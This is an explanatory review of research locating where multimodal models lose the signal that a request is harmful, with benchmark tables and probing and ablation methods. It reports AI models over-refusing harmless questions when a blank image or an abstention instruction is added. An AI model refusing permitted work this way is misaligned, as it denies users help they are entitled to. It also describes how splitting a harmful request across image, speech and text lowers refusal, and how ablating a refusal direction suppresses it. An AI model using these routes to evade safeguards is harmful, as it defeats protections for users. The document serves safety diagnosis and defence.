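# Locating where image and audio information fails to reach safety decisions inside multimodal models

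## How a multimodal model works and where a safety signal can fail

A multimodal language model takes images, video or sound as input as well as text. Developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but whether it refuses often depends on the kind of input, or modality, that carries the request. The same model may refuse a typed request but answer it when a user speaks it or submits it as a picture of the words. Researchers have been trying to find where inside the model the information that a request is harmful is lost, or where it is still present but does not lead to a refusal. The remedy depends on the location, because retraining the part that processes sound will not help if the model already recognizes the spoken request correctly.

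In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that accepts text, images and speech, for steps to produce content that degrades people of one gender. The model refused when the request was plain text. When the harmful phrase was written in an image and accompanied by a typed instruction, the model began a list of steps and then drifted into warnings. When the phrase was both written in an image and spoken, again with a typed instruction, the model gave a detailed harmful answer. Across the whole benchmark, it refused 66.5% of requests in text, 38.7% when the harmful part was spoken, 28.3% when it was written in an image, and 18.0% when it was both. These rates include only inputs that the model could describe correctly when asked a harmless question about them, so illegible lettering or garbled speech is unlikely to explain the drop.

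Not every model behaves this way. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), the refusal rate for openly harmful requests stays high when the requests are given as audio instead of text, and for Google's Gemini models it rises. A diagnosis therefore has to start from a particular model and a particular kind of input.

### From pixels and sound to an answer

Most multimodal models have three parts. An encoder turns an image or sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, which many papers call a projector or adapter, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, called the language backbone, receives the converted vectors together with the text and writes the answer.

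In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built such a model from existing parts. They took a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters from another model and joined it to GLM-5.2, a text-only backbone of 743 billion parameters. They left both unchanged and trained only a 50-million-parameter connector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, the combined model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. A backbone with no visual training can evidently use images that reach it through a small trained connector.

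The encoder divides an image into patches and produces *n* vectors, one per patch, each of width *dᵥ*. The connector maps each vector to width *d*, the width of the backbone's word vectors. The backbone also turns the typed question into *m* vectors of width *d*, one per token (a word or piece of a word). It then processes the image and question vectors together as a single table of *n + m* rows and *d* columns. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the models with a vision encoder allow at most 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 vectors per image, depending on the setting. With 280 image vectors and a 20-token question, the table has 300 rows, most of them from the image.

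Speech works the same way. Qwen3.5-Omni's audio encoder produces one vector for every 160 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second request becomes about 62 vectors (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026). Its successor, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), places vectors from images, video frames and sound in one sequence, ordered by time, with written timestamps among them.

The connector in Lee and colleagues' design processes each image patch separately, so it can strip a property from all the patches but cannot relate one patch to another. Anything that depends on two parts of an image, such as who is pointing a weapon at whom, has to come from the encoder or the backbone.

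Inside the backbone, each row passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes something and adds it:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector at position *i* as it enters the layer, and xᵢ′ is the vector that leaves it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Attention gathers information from the same position and earlier ones, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. So only attention moves information between positions, and in this standard design it moves information only to later ones. The model computes the first token of its answer from the last input position, so an image near the beginning can influence that token only if attention carries information about the image to that position.

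### Adapted, natively multimodal and encoder-free models

Developers build this design in different ways. To make an adapted model, they attach an encoder to a language model already trained on text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 in this group and contrasts them with natively multimodal models, including Gemma-4 31B. "Native" generally means that the backbone's main training included images or sound. A native model can still have an encoder. Gemma-4 31B has a vision encoder of 550 million parameters, which Google DeepMind held fixed during pre-training.

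Encoder-free models have no separate encoder to test. Gemma-4 12B cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,912 numbers per square, and turns each square into a vector of width 3,840 with little more than one matrix multiplication. It treats sound the same way, in 40-millisecond slices. Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, instead passes squares of 40 by 40 pixels through a four-layer network. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the early layers of both models' backbones largely take over the encoder's work.

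### Why refusal comes mostly from text

Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests after its main training, using examples of such requests. These examples are plentiful in text but much harder to collect as images or video. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) explain in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that multimodal models therefore typically inherit refusal from their language model backbone, with little further safety training. Audio models follow the same pattern. Foo and Lee (2026) describe them in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* as a speech front end attached to a text model that has already had its safety training.

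Pan and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o-2.6 additional safety training on a text-only dataset and measured how much of the gap to a perfect safety score this closed. It closed 48% of the gap for text requests and 25% for requests with lettering in an image. Training on a dataset that paired images with text closed 69% of the gap for the image requests and 57% for speech, although the dataset contained no speech. At least in this one model, safety training carries over between modalities, but text training helps much less with image requests than with text requests.

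The backbone's refusals also seem to depend heavily on words. Li and colleagues paired harmful images with a fixed, neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time when the image was a harmful scene and 89.2% when it contained the harmful request as lettering, and all ten models in the study showed the same tendency. They suggest that a model reads the lettering, which triggers the refusal behavior it learned from text. This does not always happen, since lettering lowered MiniCPM-o-2.6's refusal rate.

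### Reading and changing activations

Researchers study how a network turns an input into an answer by recording its activations, the vectors it computes along the way. They usually record the residual stream at one layer and one position, often the last position. We call such a vector h.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. It computes a score, w · h + b, and researchers choose w and b so that harmful inputs score high and harmless ones low. They then test the probe on inputs not used in training. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. If two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful input scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

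A high AUROC means that a linear probe can read the information, but the model may not use it. Foo and Lee found an early layer in the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni where harmful and harmless requests are almost perfectly separable (AUROC of at least 0.997), yet erasing the separating direction at that layer hardly changes the model's tendency to refuse.

The direction that they erased comes from a difference of means. Take the average activation for harmful inputs, subtract the average for harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1:

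r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

This is the refusal direction. Some researchers average over refused and answered requests instead of harmful and harmless ones. Either way, the direction also reflects any other differences between the two sets, such as length or phrasing, so carelessly chosen examples can make it unreliable.

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

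h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Steering adds some amount α of it:

h′ = h + α r̂

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let two harmless requests have activations (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1), and two harmful ones (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5). The difference of the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful request at (5, 5) has a coordinate along r̂ of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The harmless request at (2, 1) has coordinate 2, loses (1.2, 1.6), and also ends at (0.8, −0.6), so this vector alone no longer distinguishes the two requests in later layers. Steering the harmless request by α = 5 moves it from (2, 1) to (5, 5), the harmful request's original activation.

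Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run and leaves the rest alone. If the answer changes, the replaced activation affected it. For example, Li and colleagues replace a single neuron's activation during a harmful request with its average over harmless requests. This approximates what the neuron would have passed on if the request had looked safe.

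All these interventions need an outcome to measure. Counting refusals is the obvious one, but it misses small changes. Foo and Lee use a refusal margin, which compares how strongly the model favours first tokens that open a refusal ("Sorry", "Unfortunately") with first tokens that open a compliant answer ("Sure", "Here"):

G = log P(refusal openers) − log P(compliance openers)

A margin of 0 means that the two are equally likely. The average margin for harmful speech in Qwen2.5-Omni was 6.85, which corresponds to odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of refusing. The margin doesn't measure the rest of the answer, and a model that starts with "Sure" can still write something harmless.

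### One refusal direction, and then several

The use of a difference of means to study refusal goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters on text prompts. In each model, they found a single direction that suppressed refusal of harmful requests when ablated and caused refusal of harmless ones when added. The second effect is important because almost any kind of damage might stop a model from refusing, but random damage would be unlikely to make it refuse a harmless request, such as one for help with a recipe.

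Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found more than a single direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched by gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until it controlled refusal and changed little else. This produced several directions that work independently of one another, and also cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more. They also found that the difference of means captures more than refusal. Ablating it in Gemma 2 2B lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the direction found by gradient descent lowered it only to 51.4.

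*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The cosine similarity between these directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Still, steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. The difference of means therefore remains a useful tool, but if ablating one direction at a site has no effect, refusal may depend on another direction at the same site.

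### Five places where the signal can fail

Five things can go wrong between a harmful image or recording and a refusal. Researchers test for them in order from input to output, because later layers cannot recover information the encoder has discarded.

1. The encoder never captures the feature. Many audio models use an encoder that comes from a speech recogniser, and a network trained to write down words has little reason to preserve a threatening tone. An image squeezed into 70 vectors may lose its small print. A probe on the encoder's output would then do no better than guessing.

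2. The connector drops it. Lee and colleagues train theirs on questions and answers about images, and nothing in that objective rewards keeping a feature that no answer needs. The sign of this fault is a probe that succeeds before the connector and fails after it.

3. The backbone does not carry it to where the answer is formed. The feature is readable at the image or audio positions but not at the last position, where the answer begins. Distance could contribute to this. In Gemma-4 12B only about one layer in six lets a position attend to everything before it, and the other layers cover a window of nearby positions.

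4. It arrives displaced relative to the refusal direction. Return to the numerical example and suppose that the model refuses whenever the coordinate along r̂ exceeds 3.9, halfway between the two means. Now suppose that the mere presence of an image adds (−3, −4) to every activation, whatever the image shows. The harmful requests drop from 7 and 5.8 to 2 and 0.8, and the model answers both. Harmful and harmless images are still as far apart as before, and a probe trained on images would separate them without error. Papers call such a displacement a modality shift, or drift. It can also point the other way: D'Incà and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 safe and unsafe images alike lie far towards the refusal side, which makes the direction nearly useless for telling them apart.

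5. It is recognised but does not trigger refusal. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, studied six audio models on harmful recordings that the models had answered. Probes separated these from harmless recordings increasingly well in the middle and late layers, while the probability of a refusal opener stayed near zero. This is the recognition-refusal gap. It fits with a result of Zhao and colleagues from 2025, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, that text models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions.

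The last two failures are easy to confuse because in both, a probe can detect the harm but the model answers when it should refuse. Telling them apart requires checking whether harmful images or recordings lie where harmful text does along the refusal direction, and whether the model starts refusing once a correction moves them there.

A model can also have more than one fault. *VoxSafeBench* includes recordings with other people's speech in the background, a cue that privacy is at stake. GPT-4o-Audio detected the background speech in only 57.5% of cases and scored 8.3% for acting on the cue, so it usually failed to act even when it detected the speech. Better detection alone would not have brought it to the level of Gemini-3-Pro, which detected the speech in 91.5% of cases and scored 94.3% for acting on the cue.

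## Showing that the input channel changes the refusal

Before looking inside a model, researchers need to show that the kind of input changes its refusals. They do this by presenting the same harmful request in several forms and keeping everything else as similar as possible. Comparing a set of harmful photographs with a separate set of harmful texts is not enough, because the two sets may differ in more than form. If the texts are about explosives and the photographs show people smoking, a model may refuse the texts more often because their content is more harmful.

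### Building matched inputs

One test leaves the whole request in the typed text and attaches an image. The text alone is enough to determine whether to refuse, so any change in refusal means that the image interfered. Another test moves the harmful part of the request into an image or recording and leaves typed text that is harmless by itself. A drop in refusal suggests that what the model learned about refusing harmful text does not fully carry over to images or audio. A model that does well on one test can still do badly on the other.

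Pan and colleagues took 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench, an older collection of image-and-text tests, and made 24 versions of each. In 20 of these, they cut out the harmful key phrase, presented it as a generated picture, lettering, a short video, synthetic speech or some combination, and reworded the typed instruction to point to it ("The image shows..."). The other four versions each present the entire request through a single channel: typed text, lettering in an image, lettering in a video, or speech.

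Comparing spoken and typed prompts needs extra care because a voice also conveys accent, sex and mood. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, used 1,400 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 14 categories, and synthesised all of them in one neutral female American voice, so each typed prompt has a spoken version with the same words. In a separate test they varied the speaker, and the same words drew more or less harmful answers depending on accent and emotion. A study that mixes voices could mistake such differences for an effect of speech itself.

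Controls show how much of a change in refusal comes from harmful content. A blank image shows the effect of attaching any image, random noise adds visual detail without meaning, and a harmless photograph adds ordinary content. For audio, Pan and colleagues added three seconds of white noise to the spoken phrase. The refusal rate fell from 38.7% to 32.1% for MiniCPM-o-2.6 but rose from 42.1% to 51.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither audio study tested a typed request with a silent recording attached, which would be a closer counterpart to the blank image.

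### VISAFE-EVAL

VISAFE-EVAL, which Li and colleagues built to search for the neurons behind refusal, is the most complete set of image controls. They collected 1,873 harmful intents from the benchmarks MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench, cut them to 992 with a quality filter, and kept the 472 that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text.

Li and colleagues tested each intent under eight image conditions: no image, a white square, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful scene, and the request itself written in one of three styles (plain, handwritten or poster). They paired each condition with three typed texts: the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. This gave 24 combinations per intent and about 11,300 inputs per model. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

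The table below gives the percentage refused when the typed text is the harmful request. "Lettering" means the plain style.

| Model | No image | Blank | Harmless photo | Harmful image | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
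| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 91.5 | 81.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 67.8 |

In the first row, attaching a harmful image lowers Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%, a drop of 13.8 points. A blank image lowers it by 5.5 points, which leaves 8.3 points attributable to the content of the harmful image. With a noise image, the refusal rate is 84.5%, nearly the same as with a blank one.

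The harmless photograph complicates this, because with it the model refuses 90.9% of requests, as often as with no image. Compared with the photograph, harmful content accounts for the entire 14-point drop in refusal. The photograph is probably a better comparison than a white square because it resembles the harmful scene in more respects. In about half of the cases where the harmful image turned a refusal into an answer, the model referred to the image before complying. Li and colleagues suggest that the image changes how the model frames the request.

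Qwen3-VL-2B, by contrast, refuses more often when there is an image. It refuses 85.6% of the requests without an image and 95.6% with either a blank or a harmful one, so harmful content in the image does not raise the rate further. Five of the ten models refuse more than 90% of the requests under every condition, which leaves little room for an image to change their refusal rates.

The refusal rates in the no-image column are high partly because Li and colleagues kept requests that most models had refused as plain text. Some requests will have passed this filter because of their exact form, and models would tend to refuse them less often in any other form. A drop of two or three points from the no-image column is therefore weak evidence that the input channel changes refusal. Comparisons between two image conditions largely avoid this problem.

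### Harmful images and readable text

With the other typed texts, the only harm is in the image. The next table gives refusal rates for the unrelated harmless question, where a refusal is a mistake, and for the neutral instruction, where the image determines what the user is asking for.

| Model | Question, no image | Question, harmless photo | Question, harmful image | Question, lettering | Instruction, harmful image | Instruction, lettering |
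|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 32.1 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 59.9 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 42.9 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 2.7 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.8 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
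| InternVL3.5-14B | 2.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 18.3 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 32.1 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

The third column of figures has to be read against the results for the harmless photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuses harmless questions about as often with a harmful image (18.6%) as with an ordinary photograph (18.4%), so the first figure is not evidence that it reacts to the harm. Qwen3-VL-32B does react to the content, refusing 24.8% of harmless questions with a harmful image and 8.8% with an ordinary photograph.

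Writing the harmful request in the image makes eight of the ten models refuse the harmless question more often than a harmful scene does. The exceptions are the two Qwen3.5 models. Under the neutral instruction, text in the image raises refusal in all ten models, with the largest increase in GLM-4.1V-Thinking, from 10.4% to 61.7%. But when the user has already typed the same request, adding it to the image gives no extra protection, and seven models refuse less often than they do without an image.

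Pan and colleagues' results help to explain why lettering lowered refusal in MiniCPM-o-2.6. The model refuses 61.8% of requests shown entirely as lettering, nearly as many as when they are typed, but only 28.3% when just the key phrase is in the image and the rest is typed. VITA-1.5, another open model, refuses 74.7% of typed requests, 86.6% of those given entirely as lettering and 41.4% of split ones. In these two models, refusal seems to fall because the request is split between image and text, not because of the lettering itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, refuses more split requests (63.8%) than typed ones (58.6%).

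### Checking that the model understood

A model that can't make out a spoken request may reply with something irrelevant. This is not a refusal, so it lowers the refusal rate, and it isn't harmful either, so it also lowers the rate of harmful answers. Pan and colleagues therefore count only the inputs that the model understood:

conditional refusal rate = (understood and refused) / understood

conditional attack success rate = (understood and answered harmfully) / understood

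Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests as text, understands them all, refuses 80 and answers 20 harmfully. When it receives the same requests as speech, it misunderstands 40 and replies off-topic. Of the other 60, it refuses 48 and answers 12 harmfully. The raw refusal rate has dropped from 80% to 48%, as if speech had made the model less safe, while the raw rate of harmful answers has dropped from 20% to 12%, as if speech had made it safer. Among the requests the model understood, the rates are still 80% and 20%. Both raw rates dropped because the model misunderstood speech, which more safety training would not fix.

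The correction depends on how one measures understanding. Pan and colleagues give a judge model, Qwen-Plus, the harmful request and the tested model's answer. They do not separately test whether the tested model can read or hear the input. The judge counts any refusal on safety grounds as understanding, and an answer that merely repeats the lettering as a failure to understand.

This can inflate the conditional refusal rate. If a model transcribes half of the images and refuses the other half, the transcriptions don't count and its rate is 100%. This may partly explain the high rates for requests given entirely as lettering. Pan and colleagues give no rate where a model understood fewer than 20% of the inputs, which excludes the video-only results of all six open models.

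Aloufi and colleagues also check comprehension first, but sort answers into four levels: refusal, harmless answer, risky content with warnings, and plainly harmful answer, with the last two counted as unsafe. On spoken prompts that the models understood, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal refused 50.0% on average and answered unsafely 9.9% of the time. Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2% and answered unsafely 11.4% of the time. By their measure of how much safety a model loses between text and audio, Phi-4 lost 22% and Qwen2-Audio lost 31%.

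The extra levels matter because a model can avoid harm without refusing. On controversial topics, Phi-4 refused only 10.1% of the prompts, yet just 1.1% of its answers were unsafe. Similarly, in Pan and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate drops from 58.6% for typed requests to 26.4% when a generated picture carries the key phrase, but its rate of harmful answers only rises from 4.2% to 5.4%. A researcher who looked only at refusals would be trying to locate a failure that hardly increased harmful answers.

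Some of these distinctions are hard for automated judges. In a check of 50 safety responses, Aloufi and colleagues' judge agreed with a human annotator 96% of the time on comprehension but only 68% on the four-level safety label. Pan and colleagues' judge matched three annotators on 99% to 100% of refusals and 89% to 93% of comprehension labels. Small differences in conditional rates therefore deserve some caution.

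### Checking that the request is still the same

Even if the model understands the new version, moving a phrase into a picture might have made the request milder or vaguer. In *MMALIGNER*, a paper mainly about a repair method, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench. All six models refused the image-and-text version less often than the text version, by 22 to 41 percentage points. Refusal rates fell from 41.6% to 0.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 82.0% to 49.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 83.0% to 57.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's drop of 32 points is more than twice its drop in VISAFE-EVAL, where the harmful request remained in the typed text.

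Their first check was whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. GPT-5.4 mini judged that they did for 97% of the harmful pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash for 98%.

For the second, GPT-5.4 mini took the answers that the four open models gave to harmful requests they had not refused, and judged whether each one addressed the harmful intent fully, partly or not at all. Depending on the model, 83% to 98% of the answers addressed it at least partly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the drop reflects a failure of the safety mechanism, not of perception.

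The checks make a gross misunderstanding unlikely. They are less convincing on whether the request stayed equally blunt, because two prompts can share an intent even if one states it openly and the other leaves the model to infer it. For LLaVA-NeXT, only 25% of the answers fully addressed the intent, and 69% partly addressed it. The backbone may have received the topic with a weaker sign that it was harmful.

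### When an image causes too many refusals

An image can also make a model more likely to refuse questions it should answer. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, for instance about privacy, self-harm or illegal activity. They sent each question once as text alone and once with a blank white image, which was the same every time and so carried no information about the question. They ran both versions in the same session because the models' answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The table gives the percentage of 100 such borderline questions that each model refused.

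| Model | Text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51 | 83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4 | 13 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 13 |

In the first four models, the blank image raises refusal by 23 to 51 points. The changes in InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance, and the rise in Gemma-3-12B is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The first questions covered only two topics, deception and harassment. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on three of the affected models with 300 questions from ten topics, the increases were somewhat larger, at 35 to 52 points.

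Attaching the image raised the refusal rate for plainly neutral instructions by at most two points in three of the four commercial models, but from 1% to 14% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. So the image seems to lower the level of apparent danger at which a model refuses. VISAFE-EVAL would not have revealed this in Qwen3-VL-8B, where adding a blank image raised the refusal rate from 97.0% to 98.5% for harmful requests and from 2.0% to 5.3% for harmless questions. A test needs borderline requests to detect such a shift.

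Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, themselves, without a provider's moderation filter, and the effect was still there in three runs. They also ruled out input length as the cause. Text padded with about 2,300 tokens of filler produced the same 54% refusal rate as the plain text, while a blank image of about the same token count produced 86%. A line drawing of a rabbit had an effect similar to the blank image's on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, and a larger one on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

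Whether the blank image improves safety depends on the model. On harmful requests, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harmful answers from 18% to 0%, but increased Pixtral-12B's from 48% to 81% and that of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, from 37% to 76%.

### Instructions that make models refuse harmless visual questions

Over-refusal can come from the instructions as well. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain whenever the answer was uncertain or not explicitly visible. They call this a safety constraint, although it concerns unsupported answers and not dangerous ones. On VQAv2, a standard set of such questions, abstentions rose from 0% to 32% in Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0% to 13% in LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 7% to 44% in Phi-3-Vision. (The paper prints these as 0.32 and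 so on under a heading of per cent, but they must be fractions, since one entry of 0.03% would be less than one question out of 2,000.)

Many of the questions had obvious answers that the models gave without the instruction. Gupta and Chakraborty then corrupted the images and found that this still changed the score of the first word of an abstention, so the image was evidently affecting the model. This does not prove that the correct answer was available inside the model, which could also react to a corrupted image's poor quality.

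An instruction specifically about safety has a smaller and less consistent effect. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmless questions that the image could not settle, so declining to answer them was often right, but not because they were dangerous. Telling the models to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones normally changed the refusal rate by between −2.3 and +13.2 points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. InternVL3-2B's refusal rate rose by 10 to 13 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's barely changed. Instructions to refuse when evidence was lacking, or simply when a question "should not be answered", raised the rate by 18 to 45 points.

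Suresh and colleagues label each refusal as citing missing evidence, citing safety, or giving no reason. These labels are useful for any later work on activations, because a refusal direction computed by averaging all refusals together may partly represent "I can't see that" instead of "that would be harmful".

### What refusal rates cannot locate

A model's answers partly show where the failure lies. When a model gives a detailed answer to a request whose key phrase appeared only in an image, the encoder and connector must have passed on enough to identify the topic. Off-topic answers point to a problem with perception, though not to a particular component. But three different failures can produce the same answer: the model may never represent the request as harmful, it may do so and still not refuse, or the image may have shifted its activations relative to the refusal direction.

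The blank-image effect looks like a modality shift, in which any image moves the activations towards refusal, but its cause is just as hard to locate. Text about an attachment was enough to increase refusals in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not react to the blank image. It refused 40% of the borderline questions instead of 24% when a system message described any attached file as a meaningless placeholder, even though no file was attached. With commercial models, attaching an image also changes the provider's preprocessing, the request format and the number of tokens, and brings the vision encoder into use. Separating these effects requires access to the model's internals.

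## Checking what the encoder and connector pass on

A backbone can refuse a harmful image or recording only if enough information about it gets through the encoder and connector. To check this, researchers measure how well a probe can read a feature from the encoder's output and then from the connector's output.

### The before-and-after probe

The test starts with inputs labelled for one feature, such as whether a speaker is whispering. Researchers run each input through the model and save the vectors that enter the connector and those that leave it. They usually average the vectors of each image or recording into one vector before the connector and one after it. Then they train a probe on each set of vectors to predict the label, and compare the test scores. Both probes are of the same type and use the same inputs, labels and division into training and test data. Each set needs its own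 probe because the connector changes the width and meaning of the vectors.

If the same speakers appear in both the training and test data, a probe may learn to recognise their voices instead of the feature. Training a second set of probes on shuffled labels, as Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) did in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, provides a baseline. A score with the real labels is evidence only if it is clearly higher than the score with shuffled ones.

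The connector computes its output z from the encoder's output v alone, so it cannot add information about the input. Information theory expresses this as

I(y; z) ≤ I(y; v)

where I(y; v), the mutual information, is how much v reveals about the feature y. A probe's score can still go up after the connector, because the connector may put a feature into a form that is easier to read.

This cannot happen if the connector is linear, that is, if z = Wv + b. A linear probe with weights w and offset c then computes

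w · z + c = (Wᵀw) · v + (w · b + c)

and the right-hand side is just another linear probe on v. If W also never turns two different vectors into the same one, which is typical when the output is wider than the input, then every linear probe on v has an exact counterpart on z. A lower score after such a connector must come from the way the probe was trained, for instance on too few examples.

Most connectors are nonlinear, so a drop can mean either that the connector erased information or that it only rearranged it. Suppose the encoder summarises four images as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 1 and 2 are harmless and 3 and 4 are harmful. A cutoff at 2.5 separates them. If the connector turns these numbers into 1, 4, 2 and 3, no cutoff works, because the harmful images now lie between the harmless ones. A later layer can still tell them apart by checking whether a number lies between 1.5 and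 3.5. If the connector instead turns both 2 and 3 into 2, it erases the difference between a harmless image and a harmful one, and no later layer can recover it.

Rahul and colleagues found a case where information was present but a linear probe could not detect it. They studied the encoder-free Gemma-4 12B, in which a single linear step turns each short slice of sound into a vector. They trained probes to predict the pitch of the voice and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was −0.02 on the vectors that enter the backbone and 0.93 four layers later. The backbone has no other source of information about the sound, so the pitch must have been in the vectors from the start. A linear probe could hardly have found it there, because turning a waveform upside down reverses the sign of any weighted sum of its samples but leaves the pitch the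 same.

If a linear probe's score drops at the connector, researchers need further tests before they call the information lost. They can train a non-linear probe, try to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, or look for the feature in later layers. If any of these tests succeeds, the information is still there. A loss becomes more likely if they all fail, but it isn't proven, since a better probe might have succeeded.

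### How connectors change visual information

*Lost in Embeddings* by Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) is the most detailed study of image connectors and covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LLaVA's connector processes each image patch separately and keeps all 576 vectors. Qwen2.5-VL's merges every four neighbouring patches, which leaves 144 vectors, and Idefics2's condenses the whole image into 64. The connectors also change the width of the vectors, so LLaVA's outputs four times as many numbers as it takes in, Qwen2.5-VL's about 70% as many, and Idefics2's about 40%.

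Instead of probing for particular features, they first looked at which images the model represents as similar. For an image x, they found the k images with the closest vectors before the connector, did the same after it, and computed the share that appears in both lists:

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

If an image's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C before the connector and A, B and D after it, the overlap is 2/3. Measured over the 10, 50 and 100 nearest neighbours in three image sets from question-answering benchmarks, the overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2 and never exceeded 62%. For Qwen2.5-VL it was about 10%.

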